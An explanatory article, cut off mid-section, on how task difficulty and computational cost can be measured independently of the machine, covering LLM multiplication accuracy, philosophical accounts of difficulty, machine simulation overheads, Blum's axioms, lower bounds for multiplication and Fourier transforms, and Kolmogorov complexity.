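# Machine-independent measures of task difficulty and computational cost in AI evaluation

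## What task difficulty and computational cost mean

Task difficulty is how much succeeding at a task demands of whoever attempts it. Computational cost is what an attempt uses up, in steps, time, energy or money. People who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) use both ideas when they say that one test is harder than another, or that one system passed a test with fewer resources than a rival. Neither idea began with AI. Psychologists, language teachers and philosophers have their own disputes about difficulty, and computer scientists have long counted steps. All of them have to choose a unit, but minutes depend on who does the work and steps depend on the machine. Machine-independent measures are of interest because they stay exactly or roughly the same when one machine replaces another.

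Multiplication is a convenient test case. The product of 4,827 and 3,596 is 17,357,892. Someone doing long multiplication on paper multiplies single digits sixteen times, carries, and adds up four rows. With a pocket calculator, the same person presses ten keys. A language model, a program that produces text by predicting one piece after another, can write the answer directly or write out its working first. Evaluators count its output in tokens, the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. They count the underlying arithmetic in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication inside the machine, and even a small model performs billions of them per token. The model usually runs inside a harness, the software that gives it context, runs its tools and saves its notes for later steps.

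A task is a kind of problem with a criterion of success. Multiplying whole numbers is a task, and 4,827 × 3,596 is one instance of it. The solver is whatever attempts the task, such as a person with a pencil, a person with a calculator, or a model together with its harness. A solver's policy is the procedure it follows.

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, gave several language models thousands of multiplications and measured each problem by its "arithmetic load", the total number of digits in the two numbers times the number of nonzero digits. For 4,827 × 3,596 that is 8 × 8 = 64. At this load, their fitted curves give a chance of a right answer of about 18% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and about 72% for the open model Qwen3-VL-235B. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100 and began to make them only around 360, which means ten-digit numbers.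 It also wrote at least ten times as many tokens as the other models and took over an hour on runs that the others finished in minutes.

Tokens and hours are costs of an attempt, whether its answer is right or wrong. Difficulty is what success at a stated standard requires, whether or not anyone has tried. Cost and difficulty also differ in everyday tasks. *On Being Difficult* (von Kriegstein, 2019) discusses an example from the philosopher Douglas Portmore, in which someone can do a set of extremely simple sums with pencil and paper or by going out and buying a calculator. Using pencil and paper takes more effort, but Portmore denies that this makes the job more difficult and considers it just more tedious.

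### A feature of the task, or a relation to a solver

Liu and Li (2012) collected 24 definitions of task complexity. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* (Chen, Paas and Sweller, 2023) groups them as structuralist, resource requirement and interaction definitions.

Eighteen of the 24 are purely structuralist, meaning they look only at the task. Wood's 1986 measure counts the distinct acts a task involves, the pieces of information someone must process to perform them, and the relations among these. Campbell's 1988 measure counts the possible routes to an outcome, the desired outcomes, and the conflicts among them. Arithmetic load is also structuralist. Anyone can compute it without running a solver, and it predicts correctness fairly well, accounting for half or more of the variation for most of the models and input formats that Balter and colleagues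 tried.

The weak point is counting the parts of a task, because what counts as one part depends on who is doing the task. Chen and colleagues observe that the word "dog" is three elements to a beginner in English and one to a fluent reader, and that the equation 3x = 9 has fifteen interacting elements for a novice and fewer for someone who knows algebra. Language models differ in a similar way. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) reports that Llama 3 reads any whole number of up to three digits as one token, while Qwen models read digit by digit. Arithmetic load avoids this problem by fixing the decimal digit as its element, but the load then changes if the same numbers are written in binary. It also ignores carrying. The products 11 × 22 and 99 × 55 both have a load of 16, yet the first needs no carrying and the second carries in three columns. Bolton and colleagues found that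 small models' accuracy at a given digit length falls as carries increase, except at the largest size they tried, where there were too few carry-free cases to tell.

On the resource reading, a task's difficulty is the knowledge, time, attention and computation that a solver needs. The most developed philosophical version is Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015), in which an activity is difficult to the degree that it requires intense effort. Complexity and skill matter only to the extent that they require effort. Conversation in one's native language is complex but takes no effort, so Bradford does not count it as difficult. Bradford also argues that difficulty is always relative to a class of agents. Even climbing Everest is difficult only for some class of climbers, and one can imagine aliens who would climb it easily. Chen and colleagues classify resource requirements as "objective" measures,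 but Bradford's point suggests that this is too simple, since the resources required depend on the solver. *Difficulty*, a paper forthcoming in *Mind*, stays close to this reading but replaces effort with cognitive demand.

Chen and colleagues hold the interaction view, that complexity combines the material and the knowledge of the person processing it. Research on language learning instead uses separate terms. In *Task complexity, task difficulty, and task production*, Robinson (2001) uses "complexity" for the cognitive demands of a task and "difficulty" for how learners perceive it. Robinson's overview chapter, *Second language task complexity, the Cognition Hypothesis, language learning, and performance*, adds "task conditions" for the interactive aspects of performing a task. By these definitions, one pupil can find a task more difficult than another pupil does, even though its complexity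 is the same for both.

A small formula that Balter and colleagues offer as an approximation makes the interaction concrete. Suppose a multiplication takes N digit operations and the solver gets each one wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is then

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN).

Difficulty depends on both the number of steps, N, which is set by the task and the chosen method, and the solver's error rate per step, p. The solver succeeds half the time when N is about 0.69/p, so halving its error rate doubles the length of calculation it can complete at that success rate.

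### Three ways to fix the solver

Difficulty is relative, but fixing a reference point makes it a property of the task, just as "taller than Anna" is a property that a person has or lacks. There are three common ways to choose the reference point.

Difficulty can be stated for a particular solver, as in "sixteen digit products by long multiplication" or "18% for GPT-4o". Such statements are precise and easy to check, but ranking tasks this way may reflect the solver more than the tasks. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, uses a test that researchers have given to dolphins, sea lions and other animals, in which the subject sees two panels of dots and must pick the one with fewer. For a program that counts the dots, all pairs are about equally easy. For a program that throws random points at each panel and compares how many land on black, pairs with nearly equal black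 areas are hard. Similarly, someone who multiplies by rounding can treat 49 × 51 as 50² − 1, but this shortcut doesn't help someone working in columns. How a problem is presented also affects some solvers much more than others. Grok 4.20 fell to 50% accuracy at a load of about 70 when Balter and colleagues typed the numbers as numerals, and at about 51 when they showed it a picture of the numbers spelled out in words. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, both figures were about 53.

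Von Kriegstein averages over a population, so that an activity is difficult to the degree that an adult of average capabilities is likely to fail at it. Von Kriegstein argues against Bradford that if only the agent's own effort counted, Lionel Messi would do nothing more difficult on a football pitch than a recreational player who tries as hard, and Paganini's caprices would not be difficult when the violinist Jascha Heifetz plays them without effort. Using the same reference class for everyone gives the ordinary verdict in both cases. It also explains why hitting two home runs can be more difficult than chopping down a tree and making firewood of it, although the tree takes more work. Von Kriegstein keeps effort as a separate kind of difficulty, called "hardness". Bradford objects that winning the lottery is improbable and yet "difficult" only in a loose sense. Von Kriegstein accepts that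 it is difficult and denies only that it is an achievement, because the winner does not win by competence.

Choosing the population is hard, and so is deciding which advantages its members may use. Von Kriegstein wants wealth to count as lowering difficulty, since a rich person who buys an expensive car has not done something difficult, but does not want talent like Heifetz's to count that way. A calculator inside a harness could be treated as part of the solver, which can then do difficult sums, or as equipment that makes the sums easy, and nothing about the sums determines which is right. Difficulty also changes when the population does. Most attempts at the same four-digit multiplications fail in a population of models like GPT-4o and succeed in one like Gemini 3.1 Pro. Item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of solvers and the difficulty of test items together,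 is meant to separate the two, but it still needs a population to start from. Hernández-Orallo also objects that the units differ, since a difficulty of 8 on a scale of computing steps and a difficulty of 0.3 as a share of failures do not belong on one scale.

The remaining option is to take the minimum over all possible solvers. Hernández-Orallo defines a task's difficulty by the least demanding policy that succeeds at it, with demand measured by the length of the program and the number of steps it takes. This measure doesn't depend on any particular solver's talent or training, but it requires knowing the minimum, which can be hard to establish, as the history of multiplication shows. According to Communications of the ACM, Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, took up the challenge of proving that multiplying two n-digit numbers requires at least about n² steps, but instead found a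 method that takes about n^1.58.

The numbers can be split into halves, 48|27 and 35|96. The ordinary procedure multiplies each half of one number by each half of the other, which makes four products. Karatsuba's method computes three: 48 × 35 = 1,680, 27 × 96 = 2,592, and (48 + 27) × (35 + 96) = 9,825. Subtracting the first two from the third leaves 5,553, the sum of the other two ordinary products, 48 × 96 and 27 × 35. For long numbers, repeating this on the halves, and on their halves, gives the lower exponent.

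In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen reduced integer multiplication to about n(log n)(log log n) steps. Harvey and van der Hoeven, in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, removed the log log n factor, as Schönhage and Strassen had conjectured was possible. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method that goes slightly lower, past a barrier that very few people would have predicted could fall, thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI*. These results lowered the best known upper limit on the minimum number of steps, not the minimum itself, and the latest improvements have no practical use, least of all for four-digit numbers. The minimum can therefore be a valid property of a task but be little help in predicting how any existing solver will perform.

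### Finding a method and applying it

A method for solving a task may exist without the solver having it. Hernández-Orallo distinguishes generating a policy, whether by evolution, programming or learning, from applying it, and notes that people confuse the two because the same test scores are used for both. For example, asking whether an animal can learn to count is about generating a policy, while asking how well someone adds 234 and 998 assumes they already have a method.

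Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a very small, two-layer network to multiply four-digit numbers. After ordinary training on only questions and answers, it got fewer than 1% right, and a twelve-layer network did no better. The same two-layer architecture reached 100% when the training examples at first included the intermediate steps, which the researchers then removed a few at a time until only question and answer remained. The small network was therefore able to store and apply a working policy, but ordinary training did not find one.

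Each digit of a product depends on every pair of input digits that contributes to its own column or to a column on its right. With ordinary training, the network learned the digits near the two ends of the answer but got stuck on four in the middle. When Bai and colleagues also trained the network to predict the running sum, it learned the task without seeing worked steps. So how hard a method is to find depends heavily on the hints that come with the task.

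Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *Cognitive Tasks and Difficulty*, defines difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to find the simplest acceptable policy. Von Kriegstein argues that an Olympic dive is itself difficult, in addition to the difficulty of learning it. Both uses are legitimate, but they correspond to different measures of computation. Tokens per answer measure the computation used to apply a policy, and the training that produced the policy is counted separately.

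### Single instances and the standard of success

Defining the difficulty of 4,827 × 3,596 in isolation, as the minimum over all solvers, is unhelpful because the best policy for a task with one instance is to print 17,357,892. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of two tasks, one consisting only of 6/3 and the other only of 1252/626. The ideal policy for either is to print 2, so the apparent gap in difficulty disappears. It returns when both are instances of a general division task, since a general procedure usually takes more steps on longer numbers. But 13528/13528 looks easy because people have a shortcut for equal numbers, even though a general procedure may take many steps to solve it. With enough shortcuts, an instance's difficulty depends on the algorithm used. Hernández-Orallo therefore defines the difficulty of an instance relative to its task, roughly as how demanding a good general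 policy has to become before it covers that instance.

Calling a policy "good" or "acceptable" also requires choosing a standard. Hernández-Orallo counts a policy π as acceptable on task μ if R(π, μ) ≥ 1 − ε, where R(π, μ) is the policy's average result on the task, between 0 and 1, and ε is the tolerance. He argues that difficulty is undefined for many tasks until someone sets ε. In the dot-panel task, for example, the program that throws random points picks correctly 57.5% of the time with one point per panel, 74.6% with ten, about 85% with fifty and about 87% with a hundred. If the standard is 55%, one point is enough. At 80%, the standard in many animal studies, ten points are too few and fifty are enough. At 90%, even a hundred are too few, and counting the dots becomes a more attractive option.

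A multiplication answer usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. Qwen3.5-2B met this standard on 56% of the problems that Bolton and colleagues set. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so most of them would pass if the standard were an error of at most 5%.

Changing the accuracy threshold can change which solver ranks higher. On typed numerals, the curves of Balter and colleagues cross 50% accuracy at a load of about 74 for Qwen3-VL-235B and 69 for GPT-5.4. Solving the same curves for 90% accuracy gives about 51 for Qwen and 55 for GPT-5.4. Time horizons also depend on a chosen threshold. They express an AI agent's ability as the length of human work at which a statistical model predicts that the agent will succeed at a chosen rate, usually 50%.

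### Four grades of machine-independence

Long multiplication takes sixteen digit products here whether a clerk or a chip carries it out. A solver who switches to Karatsuba's method changes the policy, and therefore the count. Machine-independence concerns only changes of machine, and it has four grades. In the table, a and b are the values a measure gives to the same task, or to the same run, on machines A and B.

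| Grade | How a and b are related | What survives the change |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | a = b | Every comparison, ratios included |
| Up to an additive constant | a and b differ by at most c, with one c for all tasks | Differences much larger than c |
| Up to a polynomial factor | Each is at most a fixed polynomial of the other | The gap between polynomial and exponential growth |
| Same ranking only | Whatever scores higher on A scores higher on B | The order, without distances |

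Arithmetic load is exactly the same on every machine. The length of the shortest program for a task is stable only up to an additive constant. A program written for machine A will run on machine B with a translator in front of it, and the translator has the same length for every task. This makes comparisons between tasks reliable only when their shortest programs differ in length by more than the translator could account for. If the translator is a thousand bits long, a fifty-bit difference on one machine doesn't show which task has the shorter program on the other.

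Step counts on the standard models of a computer agree up to a polynomial factor. A run of T steps on one model may take T² on another, which is enough to erase the difference between n^1.58 and n². Harvey and van der Hoeven therefore state their bound for the multitape Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on several tapes.

If language models are treated as the machines, their accuracy is a fair example of a measure that preserves only ranking. In the fitted curves of Balter and colleagues, every model does worse as the load rises, so the models agree on which multiplications are harder but not on how much harder. The load at which accuracy drops to one half ranges from about 50 to about 75 across models. The grades are also not strictly ordered by strength. A measure of the third grade may not preserve the ranking that the fourth guarantees, because two tasks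 that take 1,000 and 1,100 steps on one machine can change places on another without breaking any polynomial bound.

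## Counting steps on different machines

The size of the polynomial factor between two machines' step counts depends on what each machine can do in one step. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, can do very little in one step. It has a finite list of internal states and one or more tapes divided into cells. Each cell holds a symbol from a fixed alphabet, and each tape has a head that rests on one cell. In one step the machine reads the symbols under its heads, then follows a fixed table of rules to write a symbol in each of those cells, move each head by at most one cell and enter its next state. Reaching a cell a thousand places away therefore takes a thousand steps.

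A random-access machine, or RAM, is closer to an ordinary computer. Its memory is a row of numbered registers that hold whole numbers, and it can reach any register equally quickly. One step carries out one instruction, such as adding two registers, comparing them or jumping to another line of the program.

Theorists charge for these instructions in two ways. Under unit cost, every instruction counts as one step, however long its numbers are. Under logarithmic cost, an instruction costs about as many steps as there are digits in the numbers and addresses it handles. The choice matters a great deal once the machine can multiply. A program that starts with 2 and squares the result thirty times has produced a number with more than a billion binary digits. Unit cost charges thirty steps for this, while a Turing machine needs over a billion steps just to write the number down. In 1979 Adi Shamir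 exploited the same loophole to factor whole numbers in a number of arithmetic steps proportional to their number of digits. Logarithmic cost closes the loophole, and so does a cap on the length of the registers. (FLOP counts for AI models also charge one unit per operation, but on numbers of fixed length.)

### Simulating one machine on another

To compare two machines, theorists program one to imitate the other and work out how many steps it needs to reproduce T steps of the original. A one-tape Turing machine can imitate a two-tape machine by storing the contents of both tapes side by side on its own tape and marking the positions of the two heads. For every step it imitates, it sweeps across everything written so far to find the marks. After T steps that stretch may be about T cells long, so the whole imitation takes on the order of T² steps.

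Frederick Hennie and Richard Stearns showed in 1966 that a machine with two tapes can do much better, imitating T steps of a machine with any fixed number of tapes in about T log T steps. Their simulator keeps each simulated head still and moves the tape's contents past it. It stores the contents in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 cells and so on, with spare room in each, so that most moves disturb only the small blocks near the head. A block of 2^i cells needs rearranging only about once in 2^i steps, so each block size adds a roughly constant amount of work per step, and there are about log T block sizes. For a million steps, ignoring constants, T² is a trillion and T log₂ T is about 20 million.

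In 1973, Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow worked out the overhead of simulating a RAM on a Turing machine and the reverse. A Turing machine can simulate a RAM by keeping a list of the registers in use and their contents, and searching the list at every instruction. If the RAM takes T steps at logarithmic cost and has no multiplication instruction, the Turing machine needs about T² steps. A RAM can simulate a Turing machine with little overhead, because it can store each tape cell in its own register.

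In 1984 Cees Slot and Peter van Emde Boas generalized such results into the invariance thesis, which proposes that reasonable machines can simulate one another with at most a polynomial overhead in time and a constant-factor overhead in memory. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because nobody has an independent definition of "reasonable". A RAM that counts each multiplication as one step does not qualify. Juris Hartmanis and Janos Simon had shown in 1974 that such a machine, if it also has bitwise logic, can solve in a polynomial number of steps everything that a Turing machine can solve in a polynomial amount of memory. The thesis therefore serves partly to define which machines are reasonable, and anyone who chooses a reference machine that it excludes loses even the polynomial guarantee.

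### Two tasks that change places

Even among machines that can simulate one another with polynomial overhead, that overhead can change which of two tasks takes more steps. One task is to check whether a string of n letters is a palindrome, which reads the same in both directions. The other is to search a text of n^1.5 letters for the letter z in the worst case, where the text has no z and the machine has to read all of it.

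A two-tape machine can copy the string onto the second tape, rewind the first, and then compare letters while one head moves forwards and the other backwards. This takes about 3n steps. On a one-tape machine, a simple program carries the first letter to the far end, compares it with the last, comes back, and repeats this on the remaining letters. These trips have lengths n, n − 1, n − 2 and so on, which add up to about n²/2. The search takes about n^1.5 steps on both machines because it needs only one pass.

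| n | Search, either machine | Palindrome, two tapes | Palindrome, one tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 300 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 50,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 500,000,000,000 |

No one-tape count in the table exceeds the square of the two-tape count, so the counts differ by at most a polynomial factor. But searching for a z takes more steps than recognising a palindrome on two tapes and fewer on one tape, and the gap grows with n in both cases. Better programs would not remove this reversal, because Hennie proved in 1965 that every one-tape machine needs a number of steps that grows as n² to recognise palindromes, and no machine can confirm that a text contains no z without reading all of it. An evaluator who ranks tasks by the fewest possible steps therefore has to name the machine, even when all the candidates are reasonable.

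The number of steps needed to multiply two numbers also depends on the machine. Harvey and van der Hoeven's n log n bound is for Turing machines with several tapes. Schönhage had already shown in 1980 that a machine whose memory is a network of pointers, which it can rewire as it runs, multiplies two n-digit numbers in a number of steps proportional to n.

### Why constant factors mean little on a Turing machine

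Suppose a Turing machine with two or more tapes solves a task in f(n) steps on inputs of length n. By the linear speedup theorem, for any constant c, however large, another machine with the same number of tapes solves the task in at most

f(n)/c + 2n + 3

steps. The new machine packs m symbols of the old one into a single symbol of a larger alphabet, much as a processor with longer words handles more digits at a time. It first spends 2n + 3 steps re-encoding the input. After that, six of its steps reproduce m steps of the original: four to read the packed cells around the heads, and up to two to update them. Any m above 6c gives the bound.

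If f(n) = n² and n = 1,000, the original machine takes a million steps. With c = 100 the bound is 10,000 + 2,003 = 12,003 steps, and with c = 1,000 it is 3,003. An evaluator therefore learns nothing from the fact that one task takes 5n² steps on some Turing machine and another takes 500n² on a different one, because there is also a machine that does the second task in about n²/2. This is one reason theorists leave out the constant and write O(n²), which means "at most some constant times n², for large n".

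The faster machine needs a much larger alphabet. For c = 100, m has to be at least 601, so if the old alphabet had three symbols, the new one has 3^601, which is more than 10^286. Nobody could build the table of rules for such a machine. Fixing the machine, including its alphabet, makes constant factors meaningful again, but they then describe the task and the machine together. The theorem also doesn't help with tasks that already need only about 2n steps, and it depends on memory being laid out on tapes. Martin Hühne proved in 1993 that linear speedup fails on machines with tree-shaped memory, at least when the imitation has to keep pace with the original as it runs.

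### Programs, tasks and Blum's axioms

A step count describes a particular program, and any task that a program can solve has infinitely many programs that solve it, because anyone can add useless instructions to one that works. Long multiplication computes 4,827 × 3,596 with 16 single-digit multiplications. Karatsuba's algorithm needs nine if it splits the numbers down to single digits, ignoring the occasional carry in the sums. Making either program count to a million first would add a million steps. To assign a step count to the task itself, someone has to choose one of these programs, and the fastest is the obvious candidate.

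In 1967 Manuel Blum asked how much of this survives if no particular machine is in view. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let Φᵢ(x) stand for the cost of running program i on input x. Blum's two axioms are:

1. Φᵢ(x) has a value exactly when program i eventually halts on x.
2. A mechanical procedure can decide, for any i, x and m, whether Φᵢ(x) = m.

The number of steps satisfies both axioms, since one can run a program for m steps and check whether it halts at exactly step m. Memory use also satisfies both if it is left undefined for programs that run forever. Program length breaks the first axiom because it is defined even for programs that never halt. The number a program prints when it halts satisfies the first axiom but breaks the second, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will eventually print 7.

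The axioms are very permissive. Someone could take ordinary step counts and change the count for one particular multiplication program to zero, and the resulting measure would still satisfy both axioms. Under that measure, multiplication takes no steps, much as it takes almost no effort for a person with a calculator.

Blum's axioms nevertheless tie all such measures together. For any two of them, Φ and Ψ, there is a computable function r such that for every program i, and for all but finitely many inputs x,

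Φᵢ(x) ≤ r(x, Ψᵢ(x)),

and the same holds with Φ and Ψ exchanged. The proof is short. Treat inputs as whole numbers. For a given x and m, go through the first x programs and keep those whose Ψ-cost on x is exactly m, which the second axiom makes possible. Let r(x, m) be the largest Φ-cost among them, which is finite by the first axiom. Program i is on the list as soon as x reaches i, so the inequality holds from there on.

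This rules out a program that scores low on one measure but above any computable bound on another. But r may grow at any computable rate, and for steps and memory the gap is already exponential. A one-tape machine that runs for T steps visits at most T + 1 cells. In the other direction, a machine with ten states and two symbols that stays within fifty cells has 10 × 50 × 2^50 possible configurations, about 5.6 × 10^17. If it repeats one, it will loop forever, so the number of configurations is the only general limit on how long it can run before halting. We therefore learn very little about a program's running time from knowing that it needed fifty cells.

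#### The speedup theorem

Blum also proved that some tasks have no fastest program. For any computable degree of speedup, such as from 2^T steps to T, there is a yes-or-no task for which every program can be replaced by another that is faster by at least that degree on all but finitely many inputs. In this example, where the first program takes 2^40 steps, about a trillion, the second takes at most 40. The second program can be improved on in the same way, and so on without end. The machine stays fixed throughout, so the speedup doesn't come from a larger alphabet, as it does in the linear speedup theorem.

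This rules out a general definition of the computation a task requires as the computation its best program uses, because some tasks have no best program. Blum constructed these tasks for the proof, and the theorem gives no reason to think that multiplication or sorting is among them. Hernández-Orallo's measure of difficulty avoids the endless sequence of better programs in another way, by also counting the program's length, which leaves only finitely many programs short enough to be the best.

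#### The gap theorem

Allowing many more steps does not always make new tasks solvable. Boris Trakhtenbrot and Allan Borodin independently proved that for any computable way of raising a limit on steps, there is a limit t for which exactly the same tasks are solvable before and after the increase. For example, there is a t such that every task solvable in 2^t(n) steps is also solvable in t(n) steps.

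The trick is to choose t(n) so that no program under consideration halts between t(n) and 2^t(n) steps. Suppose that for some input length there are three programs, which halt after 5, 20 and 1,000,000 steps. A limit of 5 is too small because 20 lies between 5 and 2^5 = 32. A limit of 20 is also too small because 1,000,000 lies between 20 and 2^20 = 1,048,576. A limit of 1,000,000 works because all three programs have halted by then. The construction includes more programs as n grows, but for each n there are only finitely many halting times to avoid.

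The theorem shows that multiplying or exponentiating a budget does not always separate harder tasks from easier ones. Budgets with gaps like this are peculiar functions that nobody would choose in practice. For ordinary budgets, the hierarchy theorems give the opposite result. For example, a Turing machine with several tapes can solve some tasks in n³ steps that no such machine can solve in n². The standard proof uses the Hennie–Stearns simulation.

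### What lower bounds add

An algorithm such as Karatsuba's gives only an upper bound on the number of steps a task requires. A lower bound applies to every possible program, including those nobody has thought of, so searching and testing cannot establish it. When a lower bound matches the upper bound, that number is the minimum for the task on that machine. Until then, there may be a faster program that nobody has found.

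People easily confuse the two. The n log n multiplication algorithm was reported in 2019 under the headline *Multiplication hits the speed limit*, but OpenAI's method has since beaten it.

The Fourier transform has had a similar history. It is closely related to integer multiplication, which Harvey and van der Hoeven reduce to a collection of Fourier transforms. The discrete Fourier transform takes n numbers, such as successive samples of a sound, and returns n others that give the strength and phase of each frequency. Each output is a weighted sum of all n inputs, so computing the outputs one at a time takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, separates the inputs in even positions from those in odd positions, transforms each half, and combines the results. Repeating the split gives log₂ n levels with n combinations each.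 For n = 1,024, this takes 10,240 operations instead of about a million.

For decades afterwards, researchers improved only the constant factor. Josh Alman and Kevin Rao's algorithm, for example, uses about (15/4) n log₂ n additions and multiplications of real numbers when n is a power of two. Such improvements are meaningful here because each arithmetic operation always counts the same, and enlarging an alphabet can't reduce the count.

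#### A lower bound and its assumptions

In a linear circuit, every operation multiplies two earlier numbers by fixed coefficients and adds the results. Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that if no coefficient is larger than some constant, say 1, then n log n is the best possible order of growth for linear circuits that compute the discrete Fourier transform of n numbers.

Each number in such a circuit is a weighted sum of the inputs, so one can treat it as a vector of n weights. Take any n of these vectors and look at the volume of the box they span, which is the absolute value of their determinant. At the start there are only the inputs themselves, and they span a volume of 1. A new vector is a sum of two old ones with coefficients no larger than 1, so it can at most double the largest volume available. After s operations the largest volume is at most 2^s. The outputs of the Fourier transform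 span a volume of n^(n/2). Hence 2^s ≥ n^(n/2), or

s ≥ (n/2) log₂ n.

For n = 1,024, this bound means that any algorithm meeting Morgenstern's condition needs at least 5,120 operations, half as many as the fast Fourier transform uses.

The argument fails without the condition, since a single operation with a coefficient of a million can multiply the volume by about a million. It also depends on scale. Dividing every output by √n reduces the final volume to 1 and removes the bound, though only the units of the answer have changed. *An Omega((n log n)/R) Lower Bound for Fourier Transform Computation* (2014) reported that nobody yet had a non-trivial lower bound without very strong assumptions about the model. The trivial bound was n, because a program has to look at all the inputs. The paper's own bound assumes a limit, R, on how badly the intermediate results may magnify errors, and the bound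 becomes weaker as R grows.

#### Below n log n

So there was room between n and n log n, and in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm that uses some of it. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, gives its running time as O(n log^0.9999999999999 n) and does not expect anyone to use it in practice soon. Others then enlarged the saving. By November, Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, had reached

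O(n (log n)^(1 − 0.0030201659)),

with a proof that they checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. Their contribution was to raise the saving in the exponent by about six billionths over the previous certified figure.

For a million inputs, lowering the exponent by 0.00302 reduces the count by about 0.8%, ignoring the constant factor. To halve the count, the number of inputs would need to have more than 10^99 digits. Yao and Liu acknowledge that the constant can't really be ignored. Their construction multiplies a basic circuit pattern by itself 11,640 times, which contributes to the constant.

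The result also depends on an unusual machine, a RAM that stores exact complex numbers and performs each arithmetic operation on them in one step. It can obtain an exact root of unity, the kind of complex number the transform uses as a weight, in a single operation. The program must spend steps preparing its other coefficients and looking up array positions, and its integers may not exceed a fixed power of n, which prevents the repeated-squaring trick with whole numbers. The coefficients may have any size, however, so the result is correct without contradicting Morgenstern's theorem, which covers only circuits with bounded coefficients.

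In November OpenAI followed with a paper that contains a faster method and a lower bound for circuits. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the bound holds even for circuits that transform several signals and share work between them.

A table of task difficulties based on the best known algorithms would have needed correcting more than once that autumn, though the task had not changed. A lower bound does not go out of date in this way, but it holds only for the kind of machine it was proved for. A bound on exact arithmetic circuits does not directly apply to programs that work on individual bits, or to programs that compute only approximate answers, which are enough for sound and image software.

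#### Matrix multiplication and borrowed limits

On 24 November OpenAI closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the number of operations needed for matrix multiplication. The textbook method takes about n³ operations to multiply two n × n matrices, or square grids of numbers. The result has n² entries, so the exponent cannot be below 2, and for half a century no one could prove a higher lower bound. OpenAI had lowered the upper bound on the exponent to 9/4 in October. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a report from the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the matching lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 10,000, this lower bound is 500 million, compared with about a trillion operations for the textbook method.

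The proof uses another task, checking a list for duplicates. If matrix multiplication were any faster, one could compress many circuits for this task into a circuit too small to perform it. The Lean version covers circuits without division. Kasanmascheff also reports a rival claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the true exponent is 2, which the checked proof rules out at least for such circuits. As with the Fourier transform, the theory is far from practice, and thezvi knows of no situation in which the 9/4 method is faster.

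The duplicate-checking step may turn out to be as important as the theorem it supports. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams read the manuscript and found it contains a proof that circuits of ordinary logic gates need at least n(log n)^a gates to spot duplicates, for some positive constant a. Earlier lower bounds for comparable tasks on such circuits were only linear, so no one could rule out that these tasks took little more work than reading the input.

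Because proofs of this sort are so rare, computer scientists often rely on conjectures instead. They show that a fast algorithm for their task would yield a surprisingly fast one for some famous task, and conclude that theirs is probably hard. Several of these conjectures were refuted in October 2026. One held that the exponent in the number of steps could not go below 2 for 3SUM, the task of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Aaronson reports that Virginia Williams and Josh Alman, using the crucial idea from an Anthropic model, solved it in O(n^1.9992) steps. Another was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3SAT, the task of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a long list of conditions with three terms each. It held that the number of steps must grow exponentially in the number of variables, n. An OpenAI model found an algorithm that takes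 roughly exp(n/√(log n)) steps.

Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* notes that hundreds of papers, in fields from databases to computational biology, had relied on the hypothesis. The lower bounds in those papers no longer have that support, although the tasks may still be hard. For most of these tasks, nobody has found a faster algorithm yet, and the new methods save little at ordinary input sizes. On a list of a million numbers, the improved exponent for 3SUM saves about 1% of the steps, ignoring constant factors.

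## Difficulty defined by the shortest and fastest solution

Counting only steps can make a task look easier than it is. A program for multiplying four-digit numbers could store all 81 million products and look up each answer in very few steps. The table would take about two billion bits, while long multiplication fits into a few lines of code. Measures from algorithmic information theory, the study of how short programs can be, count a program's length, either alone or together with its steps.

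### Program length alone

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on a reference machine U:

K_U(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }.

A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list will print them.

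U has to be universal, which means that with a suitable translator it can run any other machine's programs. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The constant c is the length of the longer of two translators, one from V to U and one from U to V. The theorem is older than the name "Kolmogorov complexity". According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Ray Solomonoff published the basic ideas in November 1960, around the time Andrei Kolmogorov began lecturing on the subject in Moscow.

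The definition also applies to tasks if the program has to succeed at the task instead of printing x. However, the shortest successful program may be too slow to be useful. Hernández-Orallo suggests that the shortest program for addition counts up one at a time, and that the shortest sudoku solver tries every possibility. Adding two twenty-digit numbers by counting takes at least 10^19 steps.

### Length plus the logarithm of time

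Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, adds the binary logarithm of the running time to the length before taking the minimum:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ steps(p) : U(p) = x }.

Doubling the number of steps adds as much as one more bit of program. Suppose that two programs solve the same task.

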